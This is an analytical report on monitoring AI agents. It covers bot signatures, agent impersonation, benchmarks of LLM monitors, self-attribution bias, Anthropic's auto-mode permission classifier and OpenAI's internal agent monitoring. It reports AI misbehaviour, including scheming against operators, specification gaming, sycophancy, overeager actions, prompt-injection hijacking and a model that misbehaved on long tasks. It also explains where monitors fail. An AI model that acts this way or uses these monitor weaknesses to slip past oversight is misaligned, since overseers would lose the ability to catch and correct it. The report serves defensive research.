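An agent that could prove its identity would not need to disguise itself. Under a standard called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against a public one. Arkose Labs' *Personal AI Like Muse Is Already Your Customer* reports that under 3% of legitimate agent sessions have a verified signature, and Hinton gives the exact figure as 2.3%. ChatGPT's agent, the only one to sign on a large scale, did so in 78.4% of its sessions. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on DataDome's observations, that Muse began signing some of its requests around 12 October.

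Without a signature, an agent's name is only text that anyone can copy. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords. Cequence counted only about two-thirds as many visits from genuine agents across five industries that week. Its *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one attacker who posed as 32 different AI bots to look for login details. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than six million requests from impostors who claimed to be AI crawlers, which collect web pages for AI companies, but were searching for passwords and private files.

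A site that skipped its checks for visitors using an agent's name would have let these attackers in. The marketplace case is the reverse of the laptop experiment, because the impostors used the same name as real agents and only their behaviour exposed them. This fits Arkose Labs' position that intent is "not inferred from identity, but determined by behavior".

### What a verified identity leaves open

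A valid signature identifies the company that runs an agent. As Gosschalk points out, it does not show who the user is or whether they approved the action. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same gap, in which a website's server communicates with an intermediary and can no longer observe the user.

Suppose a thief asks Muse to buy a phone with a stolen card, and an honest customer asks it to buy the same phone. The two sessions could have the same behaviour and the same valid signature, so a detector that used only behaviour and signatures would have to treat them alike. The twin argument therefore applies to verified agents as well. Gosschalk says that "often nothing" about the agent itself reveals a purchase with a stolen card, just as with a human shopper. The clues come from the account's history, mismatched payment details and the pace of purchases.

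The agent could refuse to help the thief, but sites cannot count on that. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) tested common browser agents on 20 kinds of abuse, including trying out stolen cards, and found that they attempted nearly every malicious request. hCaptcha sells bot protection, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The test is also more than a year old, and newer agents may refuse more often. A verified agent can also cause harm by misunderstanding an honest request, and detecting this may require a model that reads the agent's actions.

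Gosschalk recommends that sites check an agent's identity, ask for proof that a particular customer delegated the task, and confirm that the session behaves like a real customer. Proof of delegation would distinguish the honest buyer from the thief, provided the thief could not also obtain it. This proof will matter more once Muse adds its planned end-to-end encryption, because even Meta will then be unable to read a user's instructions. The third check could again flag harmless agents, since they may not behave like human customers. Cequence advises sites to reserve extra verification for payments and for changes to payees or account control. That would spare the 85% of agent visits that only read or compare, even if they look unusual.

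## Experiments on AI monitors that judge AI agents

Websites and security software mostly judge an agent from outside, by its connections, timing and clicks. The company that runs the agent can usually read its commands and their results, and sometimes its written reasoning. An AI monitor is a language model that reads this record and flags anything it judges harmful or unauthorised. Because the monitor reads text, it need not penalise an agent for acting quickly or at regular intervals. But its training and prompt also give it a standard of what is normal, and a harmless agent may depart from that standard.

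### What a monitor reads and returns

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors with a short prompt. It tells the model to act as a "rigorous safety auditor", gives it a task and a response, and asks it to answer true or false for whether it detected misbehaviour. A longer prompt also asks for the type of misbehaviour, its severity and exact quotations as evidence. Neither prompt defines misbehaviour in any detail, so most of the definition has to come from the model's training.

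Other monitors return a suspicion score, and the operator chooses a threshold. They may read a whole record at once or one step at a time, and decide in one call or several. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), one comparison found that this arrangement mattered more than how much the monitor was told, and another found that asking for only a score works worse than asking for written reasoning first.

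### Twenty-two monitors on the same responses

AutoMonitor-Bench contains 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair are to the same kind of task, but one contains misbehaviour and the other is harmless. Some of the misbehaviour is plain, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. Some is sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer after a hint that favours a wrong one, such as a user saying they are certain of it. Yang and colleagues kept a sycophantic response only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint. The rest is specification gaming, where a model appears to succeed at a task by exploiting a loophole in how its work is checked. Two reviewers had to agree on each of these cases.

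The researchers tested 22 models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false positive rates (the paper's "False Alarm Rate") varied about as widely. Monitors that missed less tended to flag more harmless responses, with a correlation of -0.54 between the two rates. But many of the 22 were worse on both rates than some other model.

The next table gives the overall rates for four monitors. Each cell shows the miss rate, then the false positive rate. In the last column, the short prompt also included a few labelled examples.

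| Monitor | Short prompt | Prompt asking for evidence | Short prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

The models differ more on some kinds of misbehaviour than their averages suggest. On insecure code and harmful requests, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the misbehaviour with the short prompt and GPT-4o-mini missed 49%, but DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 47% of the harmless responses and GPT-4o-mini 29%. On sycophancy, DeepSeek-V3 missed slightly more than GPT-4o-mini did. Replacing one model with the other would therefore change which behaviour gets flagged as well as how much. The same problem arose with the insider-threat detectors in OrgForge-IT.

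Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four monitors and raised false alarms for three. Yang and colleagues suspect that a monitor told to find quotations reads too much into harmless text. They conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Qwen3-14B was an exception. Asking for evidence lowered both its miss rate and its false alarm rate, and adding examples reduced its false alarms without increasing its misses.

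These false positive rates would be unworkable in practice. Half of the benchmark's responses contain misbehavior, so about 30% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's flags with the short prompt are false. If only 1 response in 100 contained misbehavior, the same error rates would make about 98% of its flags false. But the false positive rate should be lower in ordinary work, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses follow a harmful request or an invitation to cheat, and a monitor that reacts to the request will flag a model that handled it properly.

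### What further training changed

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two small monitors on examples of misbehaviour, using either a single kind or all 153,581 examples in their collection. The table shows some results for the larger monitor, Qwen3-8B, again with the miss rate first.

| Further training | Insecure code | Gaming in code | Sycophancy in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15%, 40% | 43%, 47% | 60%, 5% |
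| On insecure code | 0.3%, 3% | 90%, 1% | 71%, 9% |
| On sycophancy in question answering | 6%, 76% | 15%, 79% | 16%, 18% |

The monitor trained on insecure code detected insecure code almost perfectly, but it passed nearly all code with other kinds of fault as normal, so it missed 90% of the gaming. Training on sycophancy had the opposite effect, and the monitor flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless code. A developer who tested either monitor only on the kind of misbehaviour in its training data would not have noticed these errors.

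Training on the full, more varied collection did not solve the problem. Qwen3-8B then missed 78% of the gaming in code, up from 43%, and the smaller monitor's miss rate rose from 49% to 70%. The study used only one training method, and others might generalise better.

### Where monitors agree and disagree

Some tests have found much smaller differences between monitors. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found no significant difference between GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at detecting agents that covertly work against their operators. In *AutoRAS* (2026), four models were between 94.9% and 96.6% accurate at identifying nine types of failure in 100 agent runs on exam questions and maths problems. These accuracies would mean less if most runs had few of the nine failures, because a monitor that flagged nothing would also be right most of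 the time.

The first of these studies used only leading models, whereas AutoMonitor-Bench included some very small ones. The first study also measured how well each monitor ranked harmful runs above harmless ones. Two monitors can rank runs equally well but flag very different numbers of them at the same threshold if one tends to give higher scores.

Monitors with similar overall performance can also disagree about individual runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked four models to find the step at which an agent had gone wrong. All four chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs, although at least two were within one step of each other in 56. Part of the disagreement was noise, since GPT-5.5 and o3 often changed their answers when asked again. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3, which were more likely to answer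 that there was no mistake. An operator who takes a vote among several monitors may therefore be giving extra weight to the tendencies of one model family.

### The same action presented as the monitor's own

Many coding agents review their own work before anyone else does. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to see whether a model judges an action more leniently when the conversation implies that the model itself took it.

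A chat model receives a conversation as alternating user and assistant messages, and the assistant messages are its own. In the baseline condition, the researchers put the action in a user message in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appeared in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for the rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in one message.

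The main tests covered four situations:

- Models wrote patches for real software faults and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's own tests showed which patches worked.
- Models wrote patches after reading planted comments that encouraged insecure code. The researchers kept only the patches that followed the comments, and asked how risky each was and whether to approve it.
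- Models rated 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- Models with access to a company's email rated the risk of actions such as forwarding confidential documents to an outsider.

When GPT-5 judged its own patches in the baseline condition, it rated a random working patch above a random failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn condition and 89% in the same-turn condition. Ratings rose more for failing patches, which a reviewer most needs to catch, than for working ones. In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the format implied that the patch was its own.

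Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline condition but 0 when the disclosure appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction were between five and ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

The effect was generally largest when the model had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-attributing formats, it still ranked them correctly 99% of the time. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the format alone does not explain the bias, and that models in some way recognise their own work. It is less clear which format is worse, because the same-turn format worsened the ranking of patches more, but approvals of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format.

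Stating who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Each model's average rating usually varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to no one in particular.

The results for actions that the monitor did not produce are mixed. The prepared computer-use scenarios showed a clear bias even though no model had taken the actions. But when models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher if the format implied that the essay was their own. The largest shift towards harshness was 2.42 points out of 10, by Gemma 3 27B, and the largest towards leniency was 0.74.

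A developer can avoid most of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Developers may not realise they need to, because they often test monitors on a fixed set of actions from other sources, where the bias is weak. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent runs is unknown. If it persists there, a company that lets its own agent review itself but sends outside agents to a separate monitor would be judging its own agent more leniently.

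### A preference for familiar text

Self-attribution bias concerns how a model judges the same action when it is presented in two formats. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text it wrote over text by others, even when nothing in the conversation shows who wrote it. Self-preference matters more than self-attribution bias for a separate monitor, because the monitor might judge an agent built on the same model more leniently than an agent from another company.

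The usual explanation is familiarity, which researchers measure as perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, given the words before it. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × ... × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

A text's perplexity is 4 if the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 4, and 50 if it gives every word a probability of 1 in 50. Models tend to write words they assign a high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them.

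*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than human experts did. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the models tested preferred the lower-perplexity answer in a pair, whether or not they had written it. This suggests that models may favour their own answers because they prefer predictable text in general.

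If monitors have the same preference, they partly work as anomaly detectors, like the language model Angdembay used to score employees' days, though nobody designed them for that. An agent that phrased its messages or ordered its steps in an unfamiliar way would then start at a disadvantage. However, these two studies tested judgments of text quality, and a monitor could find an agent's writing poor without considering its actions harmful.

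Later work suggests that perplexity explains only part of the preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about -0.3 to -0.4 between perplexity and a judge's choices. Even when the perplexity gap between a Chinese answer and an English answer was the same as the gap between two English answers, the judge tended to favor English. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' own outputs with others' of similarly low perplexity, using a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions.

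### Why studies disagree about self-preference

A model may rank its own answer highly because the answer is better, so researchers need to control for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical questions by comparing each model's ranking of its own answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even without being told who had written it. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the other models did.

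*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also tested whether models favour their own selections. Seven of ten models at first seemed to rate their own selections above others', but this preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two models that barely distinguished good ones from bad.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a way to reconcile much of this. They point out that tests of self-preference usually look at questions the judge got wrong, because a vote for its own answer is then clearly a mistake. But a model that could not answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it might vote for its own wrong answer only because it is guessing.

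To separate the two, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and asked the judge to vote again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. For example, when GPT-4 compared summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it gave its own summary an average probability of 49% when the other summary was better. It gave equally inferior summaries by other models 67%, so it favored its own summaries less than theirs. Across 37,448 comparisons, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the corrected figure showed no self-preference or a bias against the judge's own answers.

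The remaining tenth was spread unevenly across tasks and models. The correction removed about 99% of the measured effect on a set of maths problems but only 68% on questions about truthfulness, and several Qwen2.5 models kept a clear preference for their own answers on most tasks. Differences in task and model could therefore explain why one study finds self-preference and another does not, and one would expect some to remain with open-ended medical answers. The medical result could also arise without any favouritism, because a model that has learned something false about a treatment will repeat the mistake in its answer and later judge it correct, while models that have not learned it will not.

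### The missing experiment on unfamiliar agents

No published experiment appears to vary how unfamiliar an agent is to a monitor while holding the harm of its actions fixed. The closest is probably *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which varied the agent while keeping the task and outcome fixed. Its judges assessed whether agents had succeeded rather than whether they had done harm.

Li gave three models patches that 35 versions of a coding agent had written for 250 software faults. The models saw each fault and patch, but not the agent's name, and judged whether the patch worked. Li used the software's own tests as the reference answer. All three judges' errors depended on which agent wrote the patch, even among patches for the same fault with the same test result. The judges were also more likely to accept a failed patch from a more capable agent, perhaps because its failures look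 more like working code.

In a second test, four judges read conversations between customers and two service agents, one built on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One judge favoured the agent whose success rate was nine points lower, because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. This resembles marking down an outsider for harmless behaviour, but the judge had also read the company's policy and may have been enforcing a rule that the scoring left out.

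Such differences make it risky to apply a judge's error rates on one agent to another. Suppose an old agent and a new agent each succeed half the time, and a judge accepts 80% of both agents' successes. It accepts 20% of the old agent's failures and 30% of the new agent's. The judge will report success rates of 50% and 55%. An operator who corrects the second figure with the old agent's error rates gets (0.55 - 0.20) ÷ (0.80 - 0.20), or about 58%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 55%. In Li's coding data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that error rates do not generally carry over between agents, and proposes to test whether the length of an agent's record is one reason.

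Other studies have kept the content fixed and changed the style, but they tested judges of chatbot replies, not of agents. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite replies as stories, which hardly affected how people judged their safety. The miss rates of three safety classifiers rose by 12 to 24 percentage points, while the false positive rate of a fourth, Llama Guard, rose by 6 points. *Style Over Substance* (2026) left the replies intact and changed only the text around them. Most judges rarely changed their verdicts, but a few did so often. Unfamiliar presentation can evidently lead to more flags or fewer, depending on the monitor.

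Researchers could combine these designs by taking recordings of harmless and harmful agent runs and rewriting the agent's messages in the style of several other agents, while leaving every command and its result unchanged. People would need to confirm that the rewriting had not changed how harmful each run was. The researchers could then measure each version's perplexity for the monitor and test how the false positive and miss rates vary with it. If false positives rose with perplexity, that would be direct evidence that the monitor penalises unfamiliar text.

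A simpler first step would be to report false positive rates separately for each agent. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, includes agents built on five models because operators often replace one agent with another. Its 100 runs amount to about 20 per model. Even if all 20 were harmless, false positive rates of 10% for one agent and 20% for another would mean about two and four wrongly flagged runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

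## A deployed monitor: the permission classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask for permission before most of these actions. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. By November Anthropic had made auto mode the default for new terminal sessions on every plan. Unlike false alarms in the experiments described above, the classifier's false alarms interrupt real work.

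### Two readings of each action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code can always read and search files without the classifier's review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect those edits afterwards with version control, software that records every change. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere.

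The classifier may read the same record twice. The first time, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reads the record again and reasons in writing before it decides. The first reading is quick and flags many harmless actions, and the slower second reading clears most of them.

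If the classifier flags the action again on the second reading, Claude Code blocks it and tells the agent why. The agent then usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

The classifier reads a record of the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of its actions, which might contain hostile text. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

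A monitor biased toward familiar text might penalize an unfamiliar agent for explaining itself oddly. This classifier avoids that problem because it never reads the agent's explanations, though an odd choice of commands could still count against the agent.

### A written standard of normal

Google's insider-threat detector learned what was normal from a year of staff activity. Auto mode's standard is mostly a document, a long prompt that Anthropic supplies with the product. A fixed part explains how to work out what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. An organisation can change the other three parts:

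- The description of the environment lists the code repositories, websites, storage and internal services that the classifier should trust.
- The blocking rules, more than twenty by default, cover actions such as deleting data irreversibly, sending internal data outside, weakening security and skipping review.
- The exceptions permit harmless actions that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.

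The fixed part is deliberately strict about permission. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. (A branch is a separate line of work on the same code.)

By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online copies of the project linked to it, so even a common action can look suspicious. For example, a team might save its results to the same cloud storage every day, but the classifier would treat that storage as foreign until somebody added it to the list of trusted locations.

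Anthropic can also change the standard for everyone at once. When it first described auto mode, it gave pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an example of what the rules blocked. Later versions allow this by default, so developers who had always worked that way now count as normal.

### Rewriting the defaults for an unusual organisation

An organisation describes its environment in ordinary prose, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends writing as if to a new engineer. It suggests listing the company's own code-hosting account and main internal services first, which removes the most common false positives. Trusted websites and storage come next, and the rest can wait until the classifier blocks something.

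Some defaults rest on guesses about how companies name things. The classifier treats any remote machine with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive, because software companies use those words for systems that serve customers. At a film studio, an agent would need explicit approval to open a remote session on a harmless machine called "production-audio", unless the studio had listed which machines are sensitive.

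Exceptions can include their reasons. One of Anthropic's samples allows the agent to install new versions of a program on a test system because that system is isolated from the real one and resets every night. Even without an exception, a user can override most blocking rules by requesting the exact action, though not the few rules that Anthropic or the organisation has made absolute.

Widening the standard carries risks. A company that writes its own list of blocking rules loses all the built-in ones unless the list includes a marker that keeps them. A developer's exception can also override some of the company's rules.

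Claude Code can draft the description from the project's files and from the machines, storage and command names that appeared in recent sessions. This makes past behaviour part of the standard again, which brings back the problem of contamination. If an agent has been using a service it should not use, the draft could list that service as trusted, and the developer would have to notice the mistake.

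Anthropic advises that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may also allow a risky action if it has too little context about the environment to identify the risk. An organisation with unusual systems could therefore get more mistaken blocks and more missed risks until it has rewritten the defaults, and small organisations may not have anyone with time to do that.

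### Error rates on Anthropic's own work

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before launch. The first was 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use of Claude Code. The second was 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

| Stage | Harmless actions flagged | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
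|---|---|---|---|
| First reading only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both readings | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second reading clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first one flags, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as an earlier approval of something similar.

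A false positive rate of 0.4% is low enough for everyday use, though many of the blocks may still be mistaken. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, about 83% of the blocked actions would be harmless. After a mistaken block, the agent usually only has to retry.

The 10,000 actions come from work by Anthropic employees. They probably write more software than most office workers, know better how to instruct Claude, and use systems that Anthropic's designers understand well. Anthropic doesn't report separate rates for customers. It also doesn't explain how it determined that the actions were harmless, or whether they include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. Including those would lower the false positive rate.

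The miss rate is less certain still. It was 17% on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the first reading and to choose what the classifier reads, so the results may look better than they would on new cases. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the published rates describe an older version.

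### A test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on work where the limits of the user's permission were easy to misjudge. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Some requests named one target exactly. Others were vague, covered several targets or concerned systems where a mistake would matter more. For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised, and there were similar unauthorised targets alongside them.

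The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. In the next table, an action is harmful if it affected an unauthorised target.

| Actions | Harmful: blocked, allowed | Harmless: blocked, allowed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27, 115 | 22, 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 27, 64 | 22, 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 0, 51 | 0, 42 | 100% | 0% |

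The first row shows what a user would experience, and the second shows the classifier's own decisions. Because nothing reviews file edits, they raise the overall miss rate and lower the false positive rate. Auto mode increased the share of tasks that the agent completed safely by only a small amount, from 29.7% to 32.8%.

False positives were concentrated in high-stakes work. The classifier blocked 34.8% of harmless actions on systems described as important, compared with 9.2% on other systems. It blocked 13 of the 40 harmless attempts to restart services. These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem, because after a block the agent sometimes retried the same services one at a time, and each further block was counted separately.

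Claude Opus applied the fixed rule to decide which actions were harmful, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The maintenance tools were imitations, and Ji and colleagues ran each request only once. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another small test, found a much lower rate. Auto mode blocked a necessary command in 3.9% of 102 harmless tasks, but the test used a model from OpenAI in place of Anthropic's classifier.

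### Why the two sets of rates differ

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. The overeager actions in Anthropic's test arose by accident in ordinary work, and a person had objected to each one. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets close together, and they counted any action outside the rule as harmful, whether or not a real user would have minded. More than half of the actions were harmful by this standard. The two tests also covered different mixtures of work, so neither result disproves the other.

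The same classifier could produce both false positive rates. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the harmless actions by Anthropic's employees was as ambiguous as those in the test, and that the classifier blocked 31.9% of the ambiguous ones and 0.08% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be 0.4%. On a team where half of the harmless actions were ambiguous, the rate would be about 16%. The mix of actions is invented, but it shows how the average rate can be low while the rate for people who do a particular kind of work is high.

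For that team, retries would no longer be a minor inconvenience. A session reaches the limit of 20 blocks after an average of about 5,000 harmless actions if 0.4% of them are blocked, but after 125 if 16% are.

The gap is therefore some evidence that auto mode's error rates change when the work changes, which is a form of distribution shift. It doesn't show how the classifier handles unfamiliar agents, because Ji and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the agent and the classifier. Anthropic's published rates don't compare agents either.

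### The comparison with human approval

A monitor with these faults may still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes this case, starting with how people use permission prompts. Users approve 97% of the prompts but reject 39% of the longer plans that Claude proposes, so they evidently can object when they are paying attention. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks turned off.

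Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them use Claude Code in an artificial project. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Afterwards, the classifier judged the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
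| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the conditions favoured auto mode. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas actions that look reasonable but go slightly too far are harder for the classifier to judge. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. People reject only 3% of prompts in ordinary use, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, people's false positive rate can't be much above 3%.

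Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often harm occurs across all sessions.

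A monitor is hard to judge from its blocks alone. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be mostly correct, mostly mistaken, or any mixture.

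The case for the default is convincing for a typical user who clicks through prompts. It is weaker for an organisation with unusual practices, because the classifier lacks information that the staff have. For example, an engineer can recognise an odd-looking storage address as the company's own, but someone has to add that information to the classifier's instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

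Better information about the environment seems to help. In a trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic hardened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Its miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report how the false positive rate changed. The added context might have lowered it, or new rules might have raised it.

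### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use, covering more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The remainder comes mostly from bespoke or local setups, so the most unusual users are not monitored. In the version OpenAI described in 2026, the main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and other models, some of them older, reviewed the same sessions. The monitor reads everything the agent read and did, including its reasoning. More serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

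A false positive in auto mode interrupts an agent before it acts, while a false alert from OpenAI's monitor takes up a reviewer's time. OpenAI's monitor also reads the agent's own words, so a preference for familiar text could affect the monitor in a way that it could not affect Anthropic's classifier.

OpenAI found that its monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as others. This suggests that the monitor misses few of the problems a person would notice, but it doesn't show how often the monitor raises false alarms. OpenAI has not reported the share of alerts that turned out to be harmless.

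OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a new model later exposed a limit in the company's safeguards. The model could work alone for very long periods, and during limited internal use it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable even though the sequence was not. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that judges the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false.

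OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Because every situation came from an earlier failure, the replay could not measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

OpenAI calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it hasn't published the rate of these interruptions before or after the tuning. Each time a user resumes a paused session, there is a record of a probable false alarm, so OpenAI may already have much of the data it would need to estimate that rate.

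## Adjusting a monitor for agents unlike those it was built on

Anthropic and OpenAI developed their monitors around their own agents and tested them largely on their own employees' work. An operator who applies a monitor to a different agent has to decide how far to trust the old error rates. The human cases suggest an argument for caution:

1. A monitor's standard of normal comes from the agents, labels or instructions that its developers used to build it.
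2. A new agent's harmless actions can differ from that standard in ways that change their scores.
3. The operator keeps the old threshold.
4. Harm is rare and reliable labels are scarce, so ordinary use reveals little about the monitor's errors on the new agent.
5. The error rates on the new agent may therefore be higher or lower than the old ones, and the operator cannot tell by how much without labelled cases from that agent.

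Unfamiliar agents could therefore attract fewer flags as well as more, like the Duffy-null patients.

### Testing the argument on AI agents

The claim that harmless but unfamiliar actions get different scores is the least certain step. Nobody has tested it on language-model monitors while holding the harm of the actions fixed. The evidence is more direct for small detectors trained on records of agents' behaviour.

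In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors of agents that obey an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or web page. The detectors look for signs of this in the record of the tools an agent used, such as a mail client or a payment service. The researchers trained the detectors on synthetic runs, fixed the thresholds, and then hid the tools' names so that the detectors treated every tool as new.

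| What the detector uses | Harmless runs flagged, familiar tools | Harmless runs flagged, unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of steps | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| General behaviour and counts of each tool | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| General behaviour and the order of the tools | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The agents had not behaved any differently. The training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors had never learned how to score one and happened to raise their scores when one appeared. The detector with the lowest false positive rate on familiar tools had the highest rate on unfamiliar ones.

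Abbasi and colleagues fixed most of this by hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training. The last detector's false positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, however many names they hid in the test. However, the chance that it scored a hijacked run above a harmless one still fell from 94% to 79%.

Hiding every name is an extreme test, and the runs were synthetic, but the result shows that unfamiliarity alone can cause false alarms in AI agents, as it can in people.

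### How agents differ from people

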